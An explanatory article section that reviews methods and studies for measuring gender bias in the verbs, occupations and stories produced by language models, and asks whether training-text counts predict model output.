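A researcher can apply the same method to text that a language model writes. The researcher prompts the model, collects many responses, parses them, counts each verb's male and female subjects and objects, and scores the verbs. The parsing and scoring can stay the same, but the earlier steps change because the researcher has to generate the text first.

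| | Human text | Language model output |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Documents that people wrote for other purposes | Responses to the researcher's prompts |
| Who decides each person's gender | The writers | The prompt or the model |
| Safest unit for resampling | The document | The prompt |
| Possible baselines | Usually the other gender | The other gender, human answers to the same prompt, or the training text |

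### Who decides the gender

If the prompt states the gender, the researcher can request equal numbers of stories about women and men, which removes most of the imbalance found in books. The researcher can also keep the rest of the prompt identical, so any difference beyond chance must come from the gender word.

When the prompt sets the gender, the generated text may not mention it. Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, told models to take on roles such as a female teacher in India and write a lesson plan or letter. In a letter, the subject of most verbs is likely to be "I", which a list of gendered nouns would miss, so the researcher has to take the gender from the prompt.

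The rest of the prompt can matter more than the gender word. Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, had Llama 3.3 write career plans for fictional students, 400 for men and 400 for women under each of two sets of instructions. A classifier labeled each sentence as agentic (about goals, independence or achievement) or communal (about warmth and cooperation). When the instructions told the model to rely only on the student's experience and skills, the average share of agentic sentences was 61.0% for men and 59.1% for women, a gap that chance could explain. When the instructions steered the model toward stereotypical careers, the men's share barely changed, at 63.1%, but the women's fell to 28.8%. Neither result shows what the model would do without special instructions.

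Comparing the genders can also hide a default that applies to both. Under the neutral instructions, the model recommended male-dominated occupations in 67.5% of the plans for men and the same share for women.

When a prompt leaves a character's gender open, researchers can measure which gender the model assigns. *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) prompted six models to continue a story in which a talking animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a kitchen. In the 23,800 resulting stories, 40.6% of the animals were "he" and 2.2% were "she". The rest were mostly "it" or had no pronoun.

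The stories would be a poor basis for a verb list because only about 520 of them have a female animal, and more than half of those are about cats. "Purr" could easily become one of the most female verbs just because the models more often made cats female. Kings cause the same problem in the counts from books.

### Choosing a baseline

Comparing a model's stories about women with its stories about men shows whether the model treats the two differently. To find out whether people would do the same, the researcher needs human answers to the same or a similar prompt.

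Finkley and colleagues had answers from an earlier survey of 1,327 people, who completed a nearly identical story set at the river. The respondents made 39.9% of the animals male, almost the same share as the models, but 13.4% female, about six times the models' share. So the models differed from people mainly in writing fewer female animals and more animals without a gender. The respondents were readers of a data journalism site, so they may not be typical of the public.

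Hossain and colleagues also asked 123 students to write similar career plans. Among students who had no AI help, the gap in agentic sentences between plans for men and plans for women was 11.7 percentage points. This is larger than the 1.9-point gap in the model's plans under neutral instructions, but smaller than the 34.3-point gap under biased instructions. The human figure comes from only 20 plans per gender.

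The training text is a third possible baseline, for researchers who want to know whether a model exaggerates what it learned from.

### Many samples, little evidence

A researcher can easily generate thousands of stories from one prompt, but the stories may be very similar. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) collected 40 ChatGPT responses about a non-binary character, ten for each of four prompts. The character was called Alex in 11 responses, Taylor in 10, Jordan in 8 and Jamie in 4, so four names covered 33 of the 40. If plots repeat in the same way, a single recurring scene can give a verb a high count.

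A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If each prompt produces k stories, and two stories from the same prompt have a correlation of r on the quantity being measured, then

effective number of stories = total number / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The table applies this to 1,000 stories with a modest correlation of 0.1.

| Prompts | Stories per prompt | Effective number of stories |
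|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 25 | 40 | 204 |
| 100 | 10 | 526 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

A researcher who generates a thousand stories from one prompt can measure precisely how the model responds to that prompt, but learns little about how it portrays women in general. Varying the prompts is therefore more useful than taking more samples from each one. Researchers should calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts, just as they would resample whole books.

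### Early tests

OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), included a co-occurrence test. The researchers gave the model openings such as "He was very" and "She would be described as", generated 800 continuations for each, and looked at the adjectives and adverbs in them. Words about appearance, such as "beautiful" and "gorgeous", were more common after the female openings. The test did not cover verbs, and because the researchers did not parse the text, an adjective could have described someone other than the person in the opening.

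A year later, *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* included verbs and more careful statistics. It used masked language models, which learn by filling in blanks in sentences. The researchers took the names and genders of about 250,000 politicians from the database Wikidata. They gave each model a blank followed by a name and recorded the words it ranked as most likely to fill the blank, for example the top 20 verbs in English. They then applied PMI and a version of Hoyle and colleagues' model to these words.

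The researchers left out the rest of the sentence because a fixed template can influence the answers. In Spanish, for instance, a template has to use one of two verbs for "to be", and one of them favors temporary characteristics. But without the rest of the sentence, the politician could be either the object of the verb before the name, as in "arrest Smith", or its subject, as in "said Smith", so the verb lists mix the two roles.

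It also makes verbs and adjectives harder to recognize, since taggers rely on context. The researchers kept a word if a collection of annotated sentences contained it as a verb or adjective. This let through some errors, such as *chica* and *amiga* in the published list of Spanish adjectives, which are normally nouns meaning "girl" and "friend".

In English, the words associated with female politicians included "hysterical", "fragile" and "blonde", while those associated with male politicians often described political beliefs, such as "fascist" and "bolshevik". "Marry" was strongly associated with women. Negative verbs for men included "arrest" in Russian and "sentence" in Chinese. English words for men were more often negative than those for women, but the reverse was true in Arabic, Hindi and Spanish. Larger models were not generally more biased than smaller ones. Because the names belong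 to real people, some of these associations may reflect events in politicians' lives rather than beliefs about gender.

### Bedtime stories and their readers

*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent audit of generated stories, varies the listener's gender rather than a character's. The researchers asked 16 models for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words. The prompts combined 35 countries of family origin, 12 narrators (such as a mother or an uncle) and two listeners, a daughter or a son. The researchers planned to collect five stories per combination from each model, or 67,200 in total, and had 62,873 after removing refusals and failed outputs.

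The study counted words from existing dictionaries in the stories, leaving out words that the text negates. It then compared stories for sons with stories for daughters from the same model, country and narrator.

| Category | Per 1,000 words, daughters | Per 1,000 words, sons | Adjusted change for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.1 | 34.9 | +8.5% |
| Communion (warmth and relationships) | 49.3 | 46.0 | −6.7% |
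| High assertiveness | 16.5 | 19.6 | +18.9% |
| High ability | 21.1 | 23.8 | +13.0% |
| High sociability | 37.8 | 32.3 | −14.4% |

The differences are consistent but small. The change in agency amounts to about one extra agentic word for every two 180-word stories. With the models pooled, the agency and communion rates each moved in the same direction across all 12 narrators and all 35 countries. The balance shifted toward agency for sons in each of the 15 models with enough valid stories. In GPT-4.1 the shift came mostly from fewer communal words for sons, and in Gemma 3 12B it came mostly from more agentic ones.

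Career words more than doubled, which sounds dramatic, but the whole collection contains only 320 of them.

Persuasive messages show a similar pattern. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* found more communal, emotional and polite language in messages aimed at women, and more direct and agentic language in those aimed at men.

To find out whether readers notice these differences, Muthukumarana and colleagues gave 50 matched pairs of stories to three reviewers. The reviewers compared each pair on agency, communion, ability, career and family. They mostly agreed with one another, scoring between 0.76 and 0.80 on four of the five dimensions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. (Career scored higher, but only 13 pairs were involved.)

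The reviewers agreed much less with the word counts. The correlation between their judgments and the counts was 0.67 for communion but only 0.25 for agency, 0.12 for family and 0.04 for ability. With 50 pairs, the true correlation for agency could be anywhere from about zero to 0.5. So there is good evidence that models use more agency words in stories for sons, but little evidence that readers would find those stories more agentic.

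One likely reason is that the dictionaries count words in a story regardless of which character they describe. If a brave dragon captures a timid boy, the word "brave" raises the agency count even though it describes the dragon. Linking verbs to their subjects would separate the dragon's actions from the boy's, but nobody has shown that this would bring the counts closer to readers' judgments.

The reviewers also agreed poorly with a language model that judged the same pairs. Agreement scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.36 on the four dimensions with enough data, so human readers are still needed when a model is the judge.

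Kumar and colleagues generated 23,400 texts in English and Hindi and scored each sentence by whether its vector was closer to male or female stereotype words. Three annotators then checked the score by comparing 100 pairs of texts, each with one text from a prompt that specified a personality, such as narcissism, and one from a prompt that did not. They considered the personality text more stereotyped in 66% of the English pairs and 72% of the Hindi pairs. This supports the claim that personality prompts increase stereotyping, but it doesn't validate the score, because it doesn't show whether the text the annotators chose in each pair was also the one scored as more stereotyped.

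Kumar and colleagues took some of their stereotype words from the lists by Hoyle and colleagues, and their female verbs include "rape", "persecute" and "harm". In the lists from books, "rape" is a verb with female objects, and "persecute" is probably listed with female subjects because of a parsing error. Combining the verbs into a single female list removes the distinction between subjects and objects, so a sentence about a man who persecutes people could move a text's score toward the female stereotype.

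### Who acts in generated stories

Su, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SPAGBias*, came closer to the method used on books. They had GPT-4 write 5,580 stories of up to 30 words set in 62 urban places, such as kitchens, garages and malls. Each place had 30 stories about a man, 30 about a woman and 30 about both.

They then used semantic role labeling, in which a program identifies who performs an action and who or what it affects. In a passive sentence such as "She was persecuted", the program should label the woman as the person affected, even though "she" is the grammatical subject.

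Men were the ones acting in more than 80% of their labeled roles, compared with about 50% for women, and the gap was similar in private and public places. The men's rate reached 95% in stories about a man and a woman together in a private place.

The labeling scheme also treats someone who falls or arrives as affected by the event, so a story in which a woman arrives alone at a station would lower the women's rate. A low rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that other people act on women. Listing the verbs behind each rate would show how often this happens. Su and colleagues calculated odds ratios only for adjectives, such as "gray" and "lonely" for men, although their labeled stories already contain the data needed for a verb list.

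### Reading probabilities directly

Researchers with access to the probabilities that a model assigns to the next word can compare these directly instead of generating stories. As Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) note in *Bias in Language Models*, counting the next word over many samples would eventually give the same information.

For verbs, the simplest version is a log ratio:

model log ratio = ln [ P(verb after "She") / P(verb after "He") ]

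Suppose a model gives "wept" a probability of 0.0008 after "She" and 0.0002 after "He". The ratio is 4 and its logarithm is 1.39, the same as for "weep" in the invented collection. This method works even for rare verbs, because the model gives "swooned" a probability after both pronouns even if the word never appears in 10,000 samples. If the model splits a verb into several pieces, the researcher multiplies their probabilities. But the result applies only to one opening, and comparing "At the funeral, she" with "At the funeral, he" might give a very different ratio.

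Another method is to keep the verb and compare the probabilities of the pronouns. Sabir and Sharma (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, built sentences such as "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by", which a model can complete with "him" or "her". GPT-2, an older model, split the probability into 47% for "him" and 53% for "her". Replacing only the occupation, "the chef", with "someone" lowered the share for "him" by 12 points, to 35%.

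Sabir and Sharma did not measure the effect of verbs in this way. They adjusted the model's probability using word vectors from a separate source:

score = P(pronoun) ^ (1 − similarity between pronoun and verb)

If "him" has a probability of 0.47 and its similarity to "crafted" is 0.2, the score is 0.47 to the power of 0.8, or 0.55. The more similar the words are, the higher the score. The score therefore combines the language model's associations with those in the vectors, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

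They conclude that action verbs lean male and object nouns lean female, but their figures support the claim about nouns better. Across five sets of vectors tested on their own sentences, the male pronoun scored higher in 36% to 47% of cases for nouns and 46% to 55% for verbs, so the direction for verbs depended on the vectors used. When "someone" replaced the occupation, verbs leaned female with all five sets. Verbs leaned strongly male in WinoBias, an existing set of sentences about occupations, at 81% to 93%, but GPT-2 already preferred the male pronoun in 77% of those sentences before any adjustment.

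A cleaner test would change only the verb in the sentence, for example from "crafted" to "stolen" or "praised". Any change in the pronoun's probability would then come from the verb.

### Short tests and long outputs

Probability tests take little compute and give exact results, but most people use language models to write more than one word. Lum and colleagues examined whether short tests predict bias in longer text. They studied the links between gender and 40 occupations in three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM.

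The short tests used WinoBias sentences and openings such as "accountant is". The longer tasks were to write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given job, descriptions of imaginary users of a product, and reading exercises for English learners. For these, the researchers generated 30 or 64 texts per occupation and classified each as male or female by its pronouns.

They used three measures for both kinds of test:

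- **Stereotype** is how much more often the model gives an occupation its stereotypical gender than the opposite one.
- **Neutrality** is the average distance from an even split between men and women, in either direction.
- **Skew** is the average lean toward men, so that leans in opposite directions cancel out.

A model that made every nurse a woman and every carpenter a man could have no skew and still be as far from neutral as possible.

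Among the Llama 2 models, the middle-sized one was the least biased on all three measures in the short tests. In the longer tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected by chance. Results also differed among the longer tasks, so a model that did well on bedtime stories did not necessarily do well on reading exercises. Results for the Flan-PaLM models were similarly inconsistent.

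Nine comparisons among three models are not much evidence, and the models are now old. In the final version of the study, from 2025, Lum and colleagues say that there may not yet be evidence to justify using standard benchmarks as reliable stand-ins for bias in real use. The study did not examine verbs, so it does not show whether a model's verb probabilities after "she" predict the verbs in its stories, and claims about stories should be based on counts of the verbs in them.

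### Plots, refusals and decisions

Even an accurate count of verbs can miss which character is central to a story. Su and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, label the characters in the stories about a man and a woman as leaders, supporters, observers or dependents. In public places, women were leaders more often than men, and half of the men (50.4%) were observers, but men still had the higher rate of acting. For example, a man who opens doors, orders coffee and watches a woman give a speech has more verbs than she does, even though the story is about her.

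Refusals also affect the results. In one test, Su and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether men or women were more likely to be in a place, and it declined to answer 24.78% of the time. Muthukumarana and colleagues removed 4,327 outputs, including refusals, and left one small model out of some summaries because it had too few valid stories. Removing refusals makes sense when counting words, but if a model refuses more often for one gender, it is also treating the genders differently, so an audit should report the refusal rate for each.

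A model's decisions can show gender associations that its descriptions do not. Su and colleagues asked three models to describe the typical users of six places that strongly attract one gender, such as beauty salons and industrial parks. The descriptions were mostly gender-neutral and matched the real pattern of use at most 20% of the time.

In another test, the models acted as urban planners and chose between two facilities for a community that was mostly male or mostly female. Their choices depended heavily on which gender was in the majority, and 94.5% of GPT-4's explanations mentioned links between gender and place. Planners aren't necessarily wrong to consider who lives in a community when choosing its facilities. An audit that counted words only in the user descriptions would have found almost no sign of these associations.

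## Whether training-text counts predict model behaviour

To test whether counts predict behaviour, researchers need the text that a model learned from, which most developers don't publish. Much of the evidence therefore comes from OLMo, a family of fairly small models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, releases the training text. Nearly all the evidence concerns occupations and pronouns rather than verbs.

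### Comparing the text with the output

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared the gender associated with 220 occupations in Dolma, the training text for the first OLMo models, with the gender associated with them in the models' output. They sampled 100,000 documents for each occupation and counted gendered words such as "she" and "uncle" in the sentences that mention it. They then prompted OLMo 7B with 23 openings per occupation, such as "On a typical day, the plumber", and generated 50 continuations of each opening under each of four settings. They did the same with two post-trained versions of the model, for a total of over three million texts.

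Only 28 of the 220 occupations occurred more with female words than with male ones in Dolma, and "homemaker" had the highest share of women, at 85%. Occupations with a larger share of women in Dolma also had a larger share in the output of the base model, the version before post-training. Thaler and colleagues describe this correlation as strong for all prompts and settings. But women's share in the output was on average 8.5 percentage points lower than in Dolma.

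| | Average change in women's share from Dolma | Average distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | | 25 points |
| Base model | −8.5 points | 35 points |
| After training on example answers | +10.5 points | 21 points |
| After further training on preferences | +27.1 points | 25 points |

A distance of 25 points from an even split corresponds to a 75% to 25% split. For the base model, the counts accurately predicted which occupations lean female, but were less accurate at predicting how many women the model would write about.

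The size of the drop is uncertain because the two shares don't measure quite the same thing. Thaler and colleagues kept a generated text only if all its gendered words were of one gender, but their formula for Dolma counts every gendered word. Suppose each text has two gendered words, and each word is independently female 30% of the time. Both words are then female in 9% of texts and male in 49%, and the researchers would discard the rest. Women's share of the remaining texts is 9/58, or 16%, even though 30% of the words are female. Gendered words in a short text usually refer to the same person, so the real distortion is probably smaller. But it would still lower women's share for occupations that lean male, as in the results.

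### Bias amplification

Bias amplification means that a model shows a stronger gender skew than its training data. The term comes from *Men Also Like Shopping*, in which Zhao and colleagues (2017) studied programs that label images. One task was to name the activity in a picture and the people and things involved, which gives pairs much like a verb and its subject. The paper reports that "cooking" was over 33% more likely to involve women than men in one training set, and that the trained programs widened such gaps.

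Their measure takes the gender that has more than half of the training examples for an activity and checks whether its share grows:

amplification = average over activities of (majority gender's share in predictions − its share in training data)

If women are 67% of the cooks in the training pictures and 80% in the predictions, cooking contributes 13 points.

The measure treats an even split as neutral, even when the data contain far more men than women. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, criticized it for ignoring such base rates. In the invented collection used for the verb scores, "smile" has 4,000 male and 3,000 female subjects, so men have the majority (57%), although women smile at 1.5 times the rate of men. Suppose a model trained on this text also writes about men twice as often as women, and the male share for "smile" falls to 52%. The measured bias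 would fall by 5 points, but the association with women would have grown, because women would now smile at 1.85 times the rate of men.

Wang and Russakovsky also objected that the measure mixes different kinds of amplification. A program might wrongly label a woman's activity as cooking because she is a woman, or wrongly label someone as a woman because they are cooking. Their replacement measures each direction separately and corrects for base rates. The same distinction applies to language models, where a researcher can test how "she" changes the probability of "wept" or how "wept" changes the probability of a later "she".

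The 2017 measure also misses bias when the training data are balanced. If exactly half of the cooks are men and half are women, neither gender has a majority, so cooking adds nothing to the measure even if the program labels every cook a woman. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, found that some co-occurrence measures fail on balanced data and that others miss cases in which a model reduces a bias. They propose measuring how well gender predicts the activity and how well the activity predicts gender, instead of comparing counts.

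Even a correct score of zero shows only that the model adds nothing to the bias in its data, and the model may still reproduce all of that bias, as *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) points out.

Thaler and colleagues use a simpler measure, the average change in women's share. It can hide amplification, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If women's share fell from 20% to 10% in one occupation and rose from 80% to 90% in another, the average change would be zero, although both had become more skewed. The measure can also count a move toward balance as amplification, because any rise in women's share gives a positive score. These problems matter less for the base model, because most occupations leaned male in Dolma and women's share fell further.

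Amplification is harder to establish for language models than for image labelers. An image labeler's test pictures usually come from the same source as its training pictures, so a wider gender gap in its predictions than in the training data suggests that the program widened it. A language model's output depends on the prompt. "On a typical day, the plumber" prompts a sentence about a plumber's working day, while Dolma mentions plumbers in many contexts, such as news reports and forum posts. If sentences about a plumber's working day refer to men more often than other sentences about plumbers do, a model that reproduced the gender proportions of its training text perfectly would still seem to amplify the bias. A fairer baseline would count only sentences in Dolma that resemble the prompts.

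### Changing the text and retraining

A correlation between counts and output doesn't show that the counted sentences caused the output. A model might describe plumbers as male because of sentences about plumbers, or because it generalises from sentences about similar jobs, such as mechanic and electrician. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing the sentences about plumbers and retraining the model.

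Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, did this with two versions of OLMo 2, one with one billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) and one with seven billion. They used the WinoBias test, in which each sentence mentions two professions and a pronoun, as in "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". The model must choose which person the pronoun refers to. Each sentence is paired with a copy that uses the other pronoun, and the researchers selected pairs in which the model was right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrong when it didn't.

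They then returned to an earlier saved version of the model and took the text it had been trained on next. In documents that mention these professions, they changed every pronoun that fitted the stereotype to the other gender, for example from "he" to "she". They trained the saved version on the altered text and repeated the test. The table shows how much they changed, with text measured in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes.

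| Model | Pronouns changed to | Sentence pairs tested | Documents changed | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | female | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 billion | male | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7 billion | female | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | male | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Nadkarni and colleagues measure bias as the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that go against it. This difference shrank in all four cases, and it shrank more in the smaller model, which was more biased to begin with. They plot the reductions but don't give the numbers. The larger model's results are less precise, since with 18 pairs one changed answer moves one of the two accuracy figures by 5.6 points.

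The researchers also retrained each model on the unaltered text and ran every version three times, because even identical runs gave different results. This control matters because they had picked sentences that showed bias, and some of those would probably have looked less biased after any rerun.

The experiment is good evidence that pronouns in these documents influence the bias. It is weaker evidence about grammatical links, because the researchers changed pronouns throughout a document without checking whom they referred to. In a document about a nurse and her brother, the brother's pronouns could also count toward a match. The result therefore supports counting words that appear in the same document, but it does not show whether parsed pairs would predict the model's behavior any better.

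It also doesn't show that co-occurrence is the only cause. The smaller model had already trained on 5,500 steps of unaltered text, so some of the remaining bias could come from earlier documents. A parallel experiment on facts suggests that simple co-occurrence can leave much unexplained. Nadkarni and colleagues removed documents that mention both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", just before the model would have learned it. Accuracy fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above what the model would get by always giving the most common answer. Removing every document that mentions either half brought accuracy down to that level, but required replacing 17% to 44% of the documents.

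In 2023, Biderman and colleagues tried a similar change with Pythia, an earlier family of open models. They swapped masculine and feminine pronouns late in training, and this also reduced gender bias, according to Nadkarni and colleagues. The newer experiment extends the finding to other models and an earlier stage of training. Neither experiment shows what would happen if developers altered the text throughout training, and Nadkarni and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to a fully trained model.

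### Similar text, different behavior

If counts in the training text determined behaviour, models trained on the same text would behave alike. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) compares such models directly, using a set of paired models called Ettin that range from 17 million to one billion parameters. Both models in a pair learned from the same text with nearly the same settings, but the encoder learned to fill in blanks using the words on both sides, and the decoder learned to predict the next word.

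The researchers had the models choose male, female or neutral pronouns for sentences about occupations, half stereotypically male and half stereotypically female. Both encoders and decoders favored male pronouns, but encoders chose neutral ones much more often. Among the decoders, larger models chose male pronouns less often. The same counts can therefore lead to different choices, depending on how a model learns and its size. Part of the gap between encoders and decoders may come from the test, because the researchers had encoders fill in a blank but compared the probabilities of whole sentences for decoders.

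To translate the spoken sentence "I have become a student" into Italian, a speech translation program must choose between *diventato* for a man and *diventata* for a woman. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) compared such choices with counts from MuST-C, the only collection its models were trained on. When the main model produced a feminine form, that form was rarer than the masculine one in the training text 88% of the time in Spanish, 86% in French and 92% in Italian.

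This is weaker evidence against the influence of counts than it first appears. The program receives the speaker's voice as input, and the feminine form is usually rarer, so a correct translation of a woman's words often requires the form with the lower count. Conti and colleagues removed the audio signal to test which form the models favour without it.

| | Average share or preference for masculine forms |
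|---|---|
| Training text | 68–72% |
| Transformer model, no audio | 74–81% |
| Conformer models, no audio | 63–64% |

Without audio, all the models favoured masculine forms, as the training text does. The Transformer exaggerated this preference, while the Conformers, which use a different design, weakened it. The models' training also differed, because the Transformer learned several target languages at once. Conti and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general preference for masculine forms instead of memorizing the balance for each word. In the training text, *diventato* made up 57% of the combined uses of *diventato* and *diventata*. Without audio, the Transformer gave *diventato* 85%, and with a woman's voice it gave *diventata* 99%.

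A third approach is to remove gendered words from the test. Belem and colleagues built pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun, such as "We appreciate that he's here" and the same sentence with "she". They left out sentences containing any word whose association with one gender in the Pile, a large public text collection, exceeded a PMI limit of 0.65 or 0.80. They counted a model as neutral on a pair if it gave neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other.

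The 28 models tested in 2024 were neutral on only 9% to 41% of such sentences. For "We appreciate that he's here", 22 of the 28 favoured the male version. Tightening the limit changed the results by at most 1.3 percentage points for the shortest sentences, but by up to 12 points on an older test. Model size made no consistent difference.

The PMI limits remove less than they seem to. With natural logarithms, a word with a PMI of 0.65 still appears with one gender 1.9 times as often as chance would predict, and several words with small leans in the same direction can add up. More importantly, the test doesn't correct for how common each pronoun is, as PMI does. If "he" is twice as common as "she" in the training text, a model that matched those frequencies would give "he" about twice the probability of "she" in a sentence without gender cues, and would fail the test on every such sentence.

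Pronoun frequency can't explain why some models prefer "she". On the shortest sentences under the stricter limit, OLMo 7B preferred the female version of a pair more often than the male one, by 48 percentage points, while Mixtral preferred the male version more often, by 52. On WinoBias sentences that passed the same limit, both models preferred the male version more often, OLMo by 72 points and Mixtral by 63. The type of sentence therefore matters as well as the words in it. Belem and colleagues took their counts from the Pile even for models trained on other text, so a mismatch between collections may explain some of the differences between models.

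*Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) compared occupations recommended by Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English, and Latxa, a version trained further on Basque, which has no grammatical gender. When the prompts named the United States as the host country, Llama 2's recommendations were up to four times closer to an even gender balance than Latxa's, by the paper's measures. The researchers had expected Latxa's to be less gendered. As complications, they note that Latxa began as a mostly English model and that they prompted it only in English.

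### What post-training changes

Post-training can move a model far from the counts in its original training text. In Thaler and colleagues' study, training on example answers raised women's share from 8.5 points below their share in Dolma to 10.5 points above it. The example answers leaned male, with 61% male words around occupations, but were more balanced than Dolma. Thaler and colleagues suggest that this better balance explains the rise, but it doesn't explain why the model exceeded Dolma's share of women.

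The next stage trained the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Both sets leaned male, with an average gender imbalance of 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Thaler and colleagues think this difference may have pushed the model toward women, but they did not test this explanation by retraining. If they are right, someone who counted only the preferred answers would predict a male lean, even though training on the pairs pushed the model toward women.

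After preference training, women's share was 51 percentage points higher than in Dolma for architecture and engineering but only 10 points higher for construction. The model wrote about more women in nearly every field but kept some of the old differences between fields.

Gadhia and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo 3, a later model with seven billion parameters. They had each version of the model write 2,400 stories about people with a given occupation and level of education, then used another model to identify each character's gender. The table gives the odds that the character is a woman, relative to the base model.

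| Version | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| After training on preferences | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| After training on tasks that a program can check | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 |

An odds ratio of 3.14 would raise a 50% share of women to 76%, or a 10% share to 26%. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that their counts from the example answers can't explain this shift. The 7.7% surplus of female words is too small, and most occupations lean male, which would suggest a shift in the opposite direction.

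In both studies, the researchers had to prompt the base model differently from the later versions, because base models continue text but don't reliably follow instructions. This weakens the comparisons with the base model. Gadhia and colleagues gave the base model a first-person description and the opening of a story, but gave the later versions an instruction, so the change in prompt may account for part of the 2.31. The post-trained versions all received the same kind of prompt, and the odds rose by a factor of only 1.36 between the first and last of them. Even that rise is uncertain because the intervals are wide and overlap.

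The differences between occupations persisted. The odds of a female character were 8.2 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist. This resembles the base model in Thaler and colleagues' study, where the text predicted differences between occupations better than it predicted the overall share of women. If the same holds for verbs, that would favour verb counts, because a log ratio corrects for how often a text mentions each gender. Post-training could double the number of women in a model's stories without changing how much more likely a female character is to weep than a male one.

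Post-training can also change how a model portrays each gender. When Gadhia and colleagues stated the character's gender in the prompt, stories about men were more varied in content after every later training stage than in the base model, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For stories about women, variety rose by only 0.27 standard deviations after training on example answers, and later versions showed no significant rise over the base model. A narrower range of stories could easily mean a narrower range of verbs, but this is a guess because the study didn't count verbs.

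### A test for verbs

Two studies come close to testing whether training-text counts predict model behaviour for verbs, but neither includes the counts. Sabir and Sharma used sentences with verbs such as "crafted" and describe their results as bias amplification. Male pronouns made up 72% of GPT-4o's choices and 54% of people's. They did not count how often such verbs appear with men and women in any model's training text, so their results can't show whether a model exaggerates the bias in that text. Guilbeault and Desikan found that verb phrases lean more male than noun phrases, as single verbs do, but they measured only the models, not the training text.

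Changing verbs in training text also has a precedent in a 2021 experiment cited by Nadkarni and colleagues. Wei and colleagues added and removed documents to change how often a model saw particular verbs, then tested whether it made verbs agree grammatically with their subjects.

A direct test of gendered verbs could start with a comparison. The researcher would parse a large sample of an open model's training text and calculate a log ratio for several hundred verbs. For the same verbs, the researcher would calculate the model's log ratio from its probabilities after "she" and "he", averaged over many openings taken from held-out sentences of the same kind. The two could then be related by a line:

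model log ratio = a + b × text log ratio

If b is 1, the model reproduces the differences between verbs in the text. If b is 1.2 and a is 0, the log ratio for "weep" would rise from 1.39 in the text to 1.67 in the model, so women would weep at 5.3 times the rate of men in the model's output, compared with 4 times in the text. If b is below 1, the model weakens the differences. Random errors in the text counts also pull b toward zero, so the researcher should count the verbs separately in two halves of the sample to see how noisy the counts are.

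The next step would be to change the text. In the invented collection, "weep" has 600 female and 300 male subjects. Turning 300 of the weeping women into men would give it 600 male and 300 female subjects, which matches the overall ratio of two to one and brings its log ratio to about zero. To keep the documents coherent, a program would have to change every name, noun and pronoun that refers to each of these characters. That would also change the gender of everything else they do, so the experiment needs several versions of the text:

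| Version | Change | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Shows how much results vary between runs |
| Subjects swapped | 300 women who weep become men | Changes the count for "weep" |
| Others swapped | 300 women in similar documents who don't weep become men | Changes the overall gender balance equally |
| Neighbors swapped | 300 women mentioned near "weep" but not as its subject become men | Tests whether the grammatical link matters |

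The researcher would train the same saved model several times on each version and measure its log ratio for "weep". Suppose the model's log ratio falls from 1.67 to 0.97 when the subjects change and stays at 1.67 when the neighbours change. The text's log ratio fell by 1.39 and the model's by 0.70, so about half the change carried over. If changing the neighbours had the same effect as changing the subjects, a simple count of nearby words would predict the model's behaviour about as well as a parser does.

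One verb would prove little, so the researcher should pair verbs of similar frequency and skew, then randomly choose one from each pair to change. The unchanged verbs would show whether the effect spreads. If adding sentences in which men weep also made the model more likely to describe men as sobbing, although the counts for "sob" hadn't changed, separate verb counts would miss part of what the model learned. Giving all versions of the model the same post-training and measuring them again would show how much of the difference remains in the kind of model that people use.
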